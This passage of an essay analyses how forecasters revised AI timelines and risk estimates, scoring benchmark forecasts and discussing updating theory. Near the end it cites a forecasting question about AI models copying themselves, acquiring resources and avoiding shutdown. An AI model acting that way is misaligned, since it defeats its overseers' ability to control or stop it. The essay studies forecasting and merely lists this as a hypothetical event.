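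The public evidence in the spring was also ambiguous. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible reasons why Anthropic's Mythos model jumped above the trend. Anthropic might have been behind on the index and caught up, or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for one model. AI might also have been speeding up Anthropic's research, but Todd doubted it. METR's researchers had the internal data to test these explanations and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

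Anthropic's own reports gave outsiders little help in August. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's risk report said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

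Mowshowitz answers that people inside the companies had been saying all this for months. But outsiders had some reason to discount them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. By October, Anthropic employees were estimating in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, and METR considered even that very weak evidence. A forecaster who had taken such answers at face value would have ended up closer to the November dates, but without a very good reason for the change.

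Lifland's August revision brought his Automated Coder date forward by about six months. With a λ of 0.5, the smoothing formula implies another six months should have followed. In November, his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ, but unpublished movement left over from August could explain the full three years only if λ were about 0.86. Most of November's change must have come from something that arrived after August, or from evidence the group had seen but not used.

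The longer record supports Mowshowitz a little more. Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2018 and Lifland's since 2021 each contain about ten revisions and change direction only twice. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, a series of that length would change direction at most twice about 9% of the time. That isn't much evidence of slow updating. Some of the early dates are reconstructions, the count ignores times when they repeated an old date, and the two records overlap because the men work together.

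There is a good case that the forecasts were late to reflect the part of the acceleration that Anthropic published in September and October. The group was updating its forecasts roughly once a quarter, so a lag of some weeks was likely. METR added the judgement that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. This matters more for the predicted date, because acceleration caused by AI can lead to further acceleration. On that point, the revisions look mostly like a response to new information.

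### Whether the revisions went too far

The new information in the report is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the redactions include most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and describes the people most alarmed by it as a small world. When several of them shorten their timelines after reading the same redacted report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

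Someone who had given a 4% probability to an acceleration of 1.7 or more started at odds of 1 to 24. To reach even odds, she needs evidence 24 times as likely if the acceleration is that large as if it isn't. METR's public figures are probably not that strong. An overall acceleration of 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, implies an acceleration of only about 1.2 from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and that it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which is close to Todd's suggestion that the company had been catching up.

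But the 4% came from a model that its authors never fully trusted. If Kokotajlo gave the model two-thirds of the weight and otherwise thought there was a 25% chance of such an acceleration, his starting probability would have been 11%. The evidence would then need to be only eight times as likely with such an acceleration as without one. He could also reasonably defer to METR's researchers, who had seen redacted material that he hadn't. Whether the revision was too large depends mostly on how far one trusts their judgement of that material.

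Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. If the authors had only been catching up with evidence he had already absorbed, they should have ended up near his number, but they went past it. Either they learned something from the report that he gave less weight to, or they overshot. His criticism would be easier to judge with a dated probability from him that preceded the report.

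In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses different data to argue that forecasts like these are too aggressive. OpenAI has published data on how long a task its systems can complete in its employees' actual work. From June to October 2026, the length of task they could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time-horizon trend would imply. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released comparable detail, so this doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. But it is relevant to whether faster gains on well-specified tasks will lead to the automation of research, which involves a lot of messier work.

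The November dates will be subject to drift too. Suppose someone gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, her median will have to move to what is now her 75th percentile. If her forecast has a long tail of late dates, that could be a jump of several years just because the date passed. The forecast assumes that AI companies don't deliberately slow down, so if they do so before 2028, a missed date will be much weaker evidence about how good the forecast was.

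## What resolved forecasts of AI progress show

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2027 or of AI's effect on society by 2040. But many shorter-range forecasts can now be checked, mostly about how AI systems would perform on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The outcomes can help distinguish learning from smoothing. A long run of upward revisions is consistent with both, but a forecaster who is learning should make smaller errors once she knows about her earlier ones.

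In the two-trend example, the forecaster who gave the fast trend a 30% chance expected about 0.53 doublings in the first quarter. If the fast trend holds, growth averages 0.75 doublings a quarter, so her forecast is 0.22 too low. Her error shrinks gradually as she learns from the results. After a year of results that match the fast trend, she is still 0.13 too low, and after two years 0.05. A forecaster who ignored the results would be 0.22 too low every time.

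One round of low forecasts is weak evidence that forecasters habitually underestimate AI progress, because everyone may have started from the same reasonable guess. The evidence is much stronger when people forecast too low again after learning that their last forecasts were too low. But most of the available rounds involved different people, so a later round is often everyone's first attempt.

### Three rounds of forecasts

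The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Three were about the AI benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

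| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities that AI systems would score at least as high as they did. The experts' forecasts were somewhat too low, and the superforecasters' were clearly too low.

The same tournament's forecasts about climate technology help to tell learning from smoothing. Both groups expected too much progress in that field. For 2024, the median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the median expert predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. A general reluctance to predict change would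 have made both groups too cautious about climate technology as well as AI, so their low AI forecasts probably came from their views about AI.

The second round is AI Digest's survey about the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers from the survey's 421 forecasters, whom AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and X. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each gave a central forecast, and on each question 35% to 39% of respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

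| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
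| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result. That is almost exactly the intended share, so this group estimated its own uncertainty fairly accurately.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combined two groups of forecasts and most of their error cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the record from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median around 30% below the final score, and those made after it had a median around 10% too high. The second group over-reacted slightly to a single startling result, whereas experiments have found that people under-react to strong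 evidence.

The revenue forecast was the worst miss, but some of the error came from the survey. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated starting figure accounts for roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8 times.

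LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, also asked about FrontierMath, excluding a harder tier that Epoch AI had added to the original benchmark. Panellists learned that the best system had solved 19% of the problems in April. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert then predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The public's medians were 27%, 38% and 50%.

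The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, ten points above the experts' median forecast. This was only a mild surprise, because it still fell within the typical expert's middle range of 23% to 41%. A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate. One panellist noted that scores had been rising by around five points every couple of months, and at that pace the score would have reached 40% by December. Many of those with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over.

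The longer-range forecasts have done much worse. By September 2026 the score was 94%, according to Todd, while the typical expert had given only a 25% chance of passing 93% by the end of 2030. The scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections may account for some of the rise, but errors on that scale can't explain all of it.

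Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP's panel forecast the record score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the level forecast for 2030, within weeks of the survey's close.

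Details in a reader's comment under that report make the miss look smaller. The set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so it missed by about three. The question also counts the best score on any quarter's set, so a lucky result on a small set raises the final answer, while an unlucky one doesn't lower it.

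In spring 2026, the LEAP experts' median forecast was that METR's time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos preview nearly reached that level before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar medians for superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours). Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling every seven months, the slower of the two trends in the earlier example. Evidence for a faster trend had been building for two years. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

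### Forecasters who knew their last score

LEAP's panellists made the time-horizon forecast after they could have known that their FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts were too low. It is the closest the panel has come to a second attempt, although it concerned a different measure. A few other projects provide cleaner comparisons.

In 2021, a research group at Berkeley paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict benchmark scores for June 30 of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts for 2022 with the results. The forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 68%. Their forecasts were also slightly too low on a video-recognition benchmark, but too high on one that measures resistance to deliberately misleading images.

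The MATH result came from Minerva, the model that had been one of the commenter's trip wires. Google published the result on the day of the forecast's deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecasters would have been too optimistic.

Hypermind's forecasters could then adjust, because their forecasts for June 2023 closed in August 2022, after the first results were known. The MATH score, 69.6%, fell within their range this time, but the MMLU score was again far above their range (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Steinhardt had publicly warned that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. This is good evidence that the error persisted despite feedback. Hypermind's interface may have contributed, since a participant recalled that it had limited how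 wide a forecast could be.

Other forecasters with the same information did well. Steinhardt's own forecasts were good, and the Metaculus crowd's were slightly better. His median was slightly too high for MATH, where the result fell at his 41st percentile, and slightly too low for MMLU, where it fell at his 66th. A year earlier he had been surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, but he changed his approach after one large miss.

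The tournament's superforecasters fell in between. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% in 2024. They had overlooked Minerva, which had already reached 50%. They raised their forecasts in the second stage, and at least one participant cited Hypermind's miss as a warning against underestimating progress. Their final forecasts still gave the eventual result less than a 10% chance.

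Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but far too low on revenue. In January 2026 she registered new forecasts, including ten tasks, some that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and some that it probably wouldn't. In August, the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. A forecaster who was holding back a known conclusion would be unlikely to predict too much progress one year and too little the next.

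In October 2026, Todd scored five formal forecasts that he had made as a LEAP panellist. Three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and his other two forecasts were much too low. He says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that. His best evidence is his forecast that the time horizon at 80% success would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026. This is close to what the four-month trend implies, and about twice the other panellists' medians.

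The claim is plausible but hard to check. One of his two bad misses was a forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, and LEAP's survey on that benchmark ran until December 20, 2025. If he answered near that date, he was still making a large error just before the date of his correction. His forecasts of the time horizon and company revenue are for the end of 2026, so he could only provisionally score them as within his ranges. He thinks the revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies, may turn out too high.

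The other miss was FrontierMath, where he says he forecast 32% by the end of 2026. But LEAP's question covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If he meant 2025, his forecast was about nine points too low, much like the median expert's.

### Evidence of the opposite error

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Over an earlier period, the Metaculus crowd seems to have expected slightly too much progress. One analysis covered 259 Metaculus AI questions, including some about a 2019 video-game contest between OpenAI's software and professional players. It used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime.

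The crowd forecast 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, usually within a few months. Its median probabilities added up to 17.5 expected developments, but only 11 happened. If the questions were independent and the probabilities were right, there would be a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. Using the lower probabilities at the crowd's 25th percentile, the chance would be 25%.

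On 16 questions about quantities, progress was faster than the crowd expected in eight cases and slower in eight. Only two results fell within the crowd's middle range, which should contain about half of them. These forecasters had no consistent bias in either direction, but they were greatly overconfident. The evidence that forecasters expected too much progress is weak, partly because many overdue questions had never been resolved.

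Some recent forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. Todd puts events at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, though the scenario described the single path its writers thought most likely, not their median forecast. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen had their worst results, relative to other forecasters, on RE-Bench, where both expected too much progress. They still finished 41st and 16th overall out of 413.

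Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The survey's panellists may have overestimated how fast AI's use at work would grow, although their forecast looks like an underestimate. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But the survey had given them a starting figure of 2%, so they expected use to double. A later version of the underlying study put the starting figure at about 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, use grew by only about 40%.

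### How many surprises were there?

As with Todd's early forecasts, many of the forecasts in a list of twenty low ones may come from one guess about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so the list may be weaker evidence of bias than twenty independent errors would be. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are closely related, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability.

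Suppose the errors on n questions are equally variable and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent errors. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or 1.9. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 4.2. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

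If the tournament's four AI questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters less than 1% of the time, and as badly as the experts about 13% of the time. If one trend drove all four answers, the superforecasters' result was closer to a single surprise with about a 10% chance of happening.

Many of the largest misses also come from mathematics, including those on MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the question about solving a famous open problem. Developers can check answers in mathematics automatically and train models on the results. Todd cites the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, which gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a famous open problem, and his own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated it yet. These forecasts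 are good evidence that people underestimated AI in mathematics, but weaker evidence about tasks such as planning a wedding, which Cotra found AI was still far from managing.

The choice of questions also biases the results. Survey teams tend to pick benchmarks on which AI still scores badly, because a benchmark that models have nearly mastered leaves little to forecast. A score of 2% has far more room to rise than to fall, and the reverse is true near the top of the scale. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the median forecast for a single model was 88%, but all the models Epoch AI had run could together solve only 87% of the problems. Cotra admits that she chose some of her tasks because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

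Errors that are equal in log-odds can also look different in percentage points. A forecaster who is half a log-odds unit too low misses by 12 points if she predicts a score of 50%, but by less than 4 if she predicts 90%. The biggest surprises in percentage points therefore come when benchmark scores are in the middle of their rise, whoever is forecasting.

Deadlines add another bias. AI progress can exceed a forecast for 2030 as early as 2026, as it did with LiveCodeBench Pro, but nobody can be sure that a forecast for 2030 is too high until 2030. Nearly all the errors found early will therefore be underestimates. Metaculus had the same problem with questions about dates. Six of the seven that had resolved did so earlier than predicted, but only two had resolved of the five that the crowd thought at least 75% likely to do so by the time of the count. The fairest comparisons use forecasts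 whose deadlines have passed, and on those LEAP's record is much less bad.

### Whether the gap narrowed

One rough way to compare the rounds is by the percentage of the actual gain in a score that the median forecaster expected. At 100%, the forecast was exactly right, and lower percentages mean the forecaster expected too little progress.

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Benchmark | Expected gain | Actual gain | Share expected |
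|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hypermind | MATH | 6 points | 43 points | 13% |
| Around the end of 2024 | AI Digest | Cybench | 27 points | 47 points | 57% |
| Around the end of 2024 | AI Digest | OSWorld | 36 points | 48 points | 74% |
| Around the end of 2024 | AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified | 33 points | 26 points | 127% |
| Summer 2025 | LEAP experts | FrontierMath | 12 points | 22 points | 55% |
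| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro | 7 points | at least 27 points | at most 28% |

The gap was smallest in the AI Digest survey, whose respondents expected fast progress from the start, and it widened again with LEAP. These changes probably reflect who was answering more than what anyone had learned between surveys. The first and last rows also depend heavily on one model release and a 15-problem test.

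Even a constant gap wouldn't prove that forecasters had failed to learn. If AI progress keeps speeding up, someone who correctly learns last year's rate will forecast too low again this year, just as the productivity forecasters were late at each turning point. This explanation fits the LEAP panel's time-horizon forecast less well, because the panel's median matched a rate that had already been out of date for some time. But that is only one forecast, and it won't resolve until the end of 2026.

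A proper test needs the same people to forecast similar quantities again after seeing how they did. AI Digest ran a second survey in January 2026, when the 2025 results were available, asking about the end of 2026. Among people who took part in both years, an analyst could check whether those whose 2025 forecasts were furthest below the results were still too low in 2026. Comparing participants with one another would also remove much of the effect of a general speed-up, which surprises everyone.

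## Revisions of risk estimates that may never be scored

People can eventually check benchmark forecasts against results, but they may never be able to score a forecast that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. If the catastrophe happens, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, the forecaster who gave the lowest number will have the best score, whatever the true risk was. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that the second forecaster gets the better score, and a 10% chance that no one is left to score either of them.

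Comparing belief movement with uncertainty reduction runs into the same problem. A forecaster who starts at 5%, learns nothing along the way and survives will drop to zero, a movement of 0.0025 against an uncertainty reduction of 0.0475. She seems to have moved far too little because nearly all of her expected movement comes from the unrecorded cases where she does not survive and her estimate jumps to 100%.

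An analyst can still check whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent. The forecaster's estimate today should equal the estimate she expects, on average, to give later, and it should agree with her estimates of the risk if AI progress turns out fast or slow. She could pass both checks and still be badly wrong about the risk.

### Expecting to worry more later

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that many people who aren't very worried about AI would become more worried if they could see future systems up close. If they can predict that reaction and they trust it, they should be more worried now.

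His example uses GPT-6, then a distant prospect. Suppose someone gives it an 80% chance of being frighteningly capable, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate should already be

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42%.

But a capable GPT-6 is hard to imagine, so when someone asks her today, she says the risk in that case would be only 20%. This gives an overall estimate of 18%. Then the model arrives, it frightens her, and she finds that she puts the risk at 50% after all.

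A bettor who anticipated this could take her money. Before the release, she thinks a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens, valid only if GPT-6 proves capable, is worth $20, so she would sell it for $30. After the release, she would value it at $50.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk at 5% by 2070, and the chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these estimates imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists, so he would still be 92% sure that things would be fine after watching machines outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

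Carlsmith blames a gap between what people accept in the abstract and what feels real to them. A recruit can say that he expects the trenches to be terrible and still be shocked when he gets there. Carlsmith noticed the same thing in his own reaction to a paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town. It made him feel that we might be living in a simulation, although he would have predicted such an experiment with great confidence.

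This delay differs from smoothing. The forecaster reports what she believes, but she hasn't yet updated her belief to reflect what she knows. We would expect her forecasts to jump after vivid demonstrations, including ones that matched the trend she had predicted.

The argument assumes that the later self is the better judge, and Carlsmith admits that this isn't always true. Someone afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. He trusts his future self about AI mainly because he will have more evidence by then. He also applies the rule in reverse, so that people who expect to find advanced AI less alarming in person should be less worried now.

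Some people can also reasonably expect to grow more worried, within limits. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, although they will probably survive. Someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably come, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position. But the missing sign only justifies a rise from 8% to 10%. If the passengers' estimate jumps to 50%, they must have learned something else or been wrong before.

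Finally, Carlsmith warns against taking the theory too seriously. Someone who once estimated 0.1% and now finds an estimate of 20% more plausible might hold her new estimate down, because such a large rise makes her past self look incoherent. He thinks she should admit that the old number was wrong. The martingale property is useful for detecting smoothing in a forecasting record, but a forecaster who tries to make her own record appear to satisfy it may end up smoothing her estimates.

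Hearing the arguments about AI risk for the first time can change people's estimates a lot. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Eighty-nine people answered both times. Among those with little knowledge of the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. This looks like learning, since the experts had presumably heard the arguments already. But the audience had chosen to come, and a talk by a good sceptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. A follow-up survey a month later would show how much of the rise lasted.

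### How often an estimate should move

Thomas Kwa makes a related claim about the frequency of revisions. Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, starts with someone at 50%. Her squared movements should add up to 0.25 on average by the time she knows the answer. A one-point move adds only 0.01² = 0.0001, so if she always moves one point at a time, she will need

0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500 moves

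on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five moves a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice, because some evidence comes in larger pieces. He guesses that an ideal market price for the risk would move by a point in about half of all weeks.

A commenter named Lawrence replied that the result depends heavily on the size of each revision. If the forecaster moves ten points at a time, she needs only 25 moves. In his most extreme case, she thinks there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that could come without warning at any time in the next ten years. Her estimate then falls by about a tenth of a point a week for as long as nothing happens. There is a 50% chance that the catastrophe occurs and she jumps to 100%, so the expected number of large revisions over the decade is one half. If the catastrophe never comes, her record will show only the small weekly declines,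 even though she made no mistake.

In a joint statement, the two then agreed that some models of the evidence imply a one-point move in most weeks and others don't. They thought Lawrence's case, in which there is no warning at all, would almost never apply to a sufficiently intelligent forecaster. Weekly moves would still be common even if occasional ten-point revisions accounted for nearly half the variance. But they advised against trying to make a small revision every week, because fixating on individual news stories is a poor way to think about the question.

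Kwa's expected number of one-point moves is much smaller for people who think the risk is low. Someone whose estimate is 5% should make 475 of them on average, or about six a year if she is forecasting to 2100. An estimate of 0.1% can't fall by a point and has at most a 9% chance of ever rising by one, so a sceptic whose estimate hasn't changed in years may be rational.

Too much movement is easier to criticise. One of Kwa's readers noticed their own estimate moving by five percentage points every one to three weeks. At one such move every two weeks, a forecaster who started at 50% would reach her expected total squared movement of 0.25 in under four years. Regular swings are even harder to justify. A forecaster at 20% can assign a probability of at most two-thirds to reaching 30%, and from there at most seven-eighths to returning to 20%. Ten consecutive swings up and back therefore have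 a probability of at most 0.5%.

Carlsmith reports good days and bad days of this kind. Grace's explanation is that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind on different days. If she is right, the average of several days' answers would be a better estimate than any one of them, and the results of a survey that people answer only once will be very noisy.

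### Using conditional forecasts as a check

Conditional forecasts let an analyst check a revision without waiting for the catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives fast AI progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. She puts the risk at 15% if progress is fast and 2.5% if it is slow. Her overall estimate is

0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5%.

A year later she thinks fast progress is 50% likely. If nothing else has changed, her own numbers imply

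0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 8.75%.

Suppose she reports 5.5%. She may be holding back, having published only 13% of the change, or she may have changed her view of the risk itself. For example, progress in AI safety might have persuaded her that the risk is 9.5% if AI progress is fast and 1.5% if it is slow, which average 5.5%. The analyst can find out which explanation is right by asking for the conditional forecasts again. If she repeats 15% and 2.5%, those forecasts are inconsistent with her 5.5%. If she gives lower numbers, she can explain what lowered them.

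The check gets stronger once people know how fast progress was. If it was fast, her estimate should then be 15% on average, though other things she has learned by then may move it up or down. One forecaster could have good reasons to be well below that. If a whole panel ended up far below its old conditional forecasts, it should explain why, though a single piece of reassuring news could have moved everyone.

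People can understand a conditional question in two ways, so its wording matters. Suppose a survey asks about the risk if the US passes strict AI rules. The rules might lower the risk, but their passage might also mean that AI had done something alarming. A forecaster could consider only the effect of the rules, or she could also consider what she would infer from their passage. Only the second kind of answer can be averaged as above.

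### What happened when sceptics and worriers argued

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave specialists and superforecasters incentives to share persuasive arguments with each other, but neither group persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

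Some critics thought the participants hadn't engaged with the arguments for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a second study in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. The question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

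| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the figures don't clearly show that they became more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate may have had little effect on this. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had revised because governments and the public were responding to AI. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. Another went from 21% to 18%, mostly after thinking harder about regulation, which had played little part in the original estimate.

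Small changes are common in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. In the AI study, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well by the end. That counts against the theory that they hadn't understood each other, although people can repeat an argument without having weighed it fairly.

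Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how various events before 2030 would change each person's estimate. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

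These answers are of limited use for catching inconsistency. Participants estimated the risk if the event happened, but the researchers calculated the estimate for if it didn't from the other answers, so no participant could contradict herself. The answers are still a dated record of how participants said they would revise their estimates. If one of these events occurs, the institute could ask the same 22 people for new estimates and compare them with the ones they gave in advance. The median participant in both groups also said that faster US economic growth wouldn't change their estimate at all, so they would need to explain themselves if they later cited growth as a reason for a revision.

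The sceptics' estimates imply that the arrival of very capable AI would barely raise their concern. Their median chance of AI surpassing people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%. If all the risk came from such AI, its arrival would raise their risk estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Carlsmith would ask whether they really expect to feel that way. But the sceptics also expected AI to become the main force shaping the future much later than the concerned group did, with median dates of 2450 and 2045 respectively. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of very bad outcomes, not far below the concerned group's 40%. A sceptic who came to expect AI to become the main force shaping the future in the 2030s could reasonably assign much of her 30% to this century.

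For each group, the most informative question that could be answered before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This could reflect a desire to conform to the consensus, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important news. Either way, a group whose members wait for one another will tend to revise its estimates late and all at once.

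One of these questions is almost a direct test of whether superforecasters are too slow. It asks whether their median estimate of extinction from AI, about 0.4% in 2022, will be at least 5% in 2030. A single forecaster at 0.4% could give at most an 8% chance to their own estimate rising that far. The median sceptic gave the superforecasters' median a 5% chance of reaching that level, while the median concerned participant gave it 30%. The concerned group evidently thought the superforecasters would meet evidence they weren't expecting, and by 2030 we should know whether they did.

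Surveys of AI researchers show little movement either, though they are hard to interpret. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in both 2022 and 2023 that a majority gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Between those surveys, the expected date of human-level AI moved more than a decade earlier. If researchers think faster progress is more dangerous, their risk estimates should have risen too. The estimates may have risen without changing the survey result, because someone who went from 5% to 9% would be in that majority both times.

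### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

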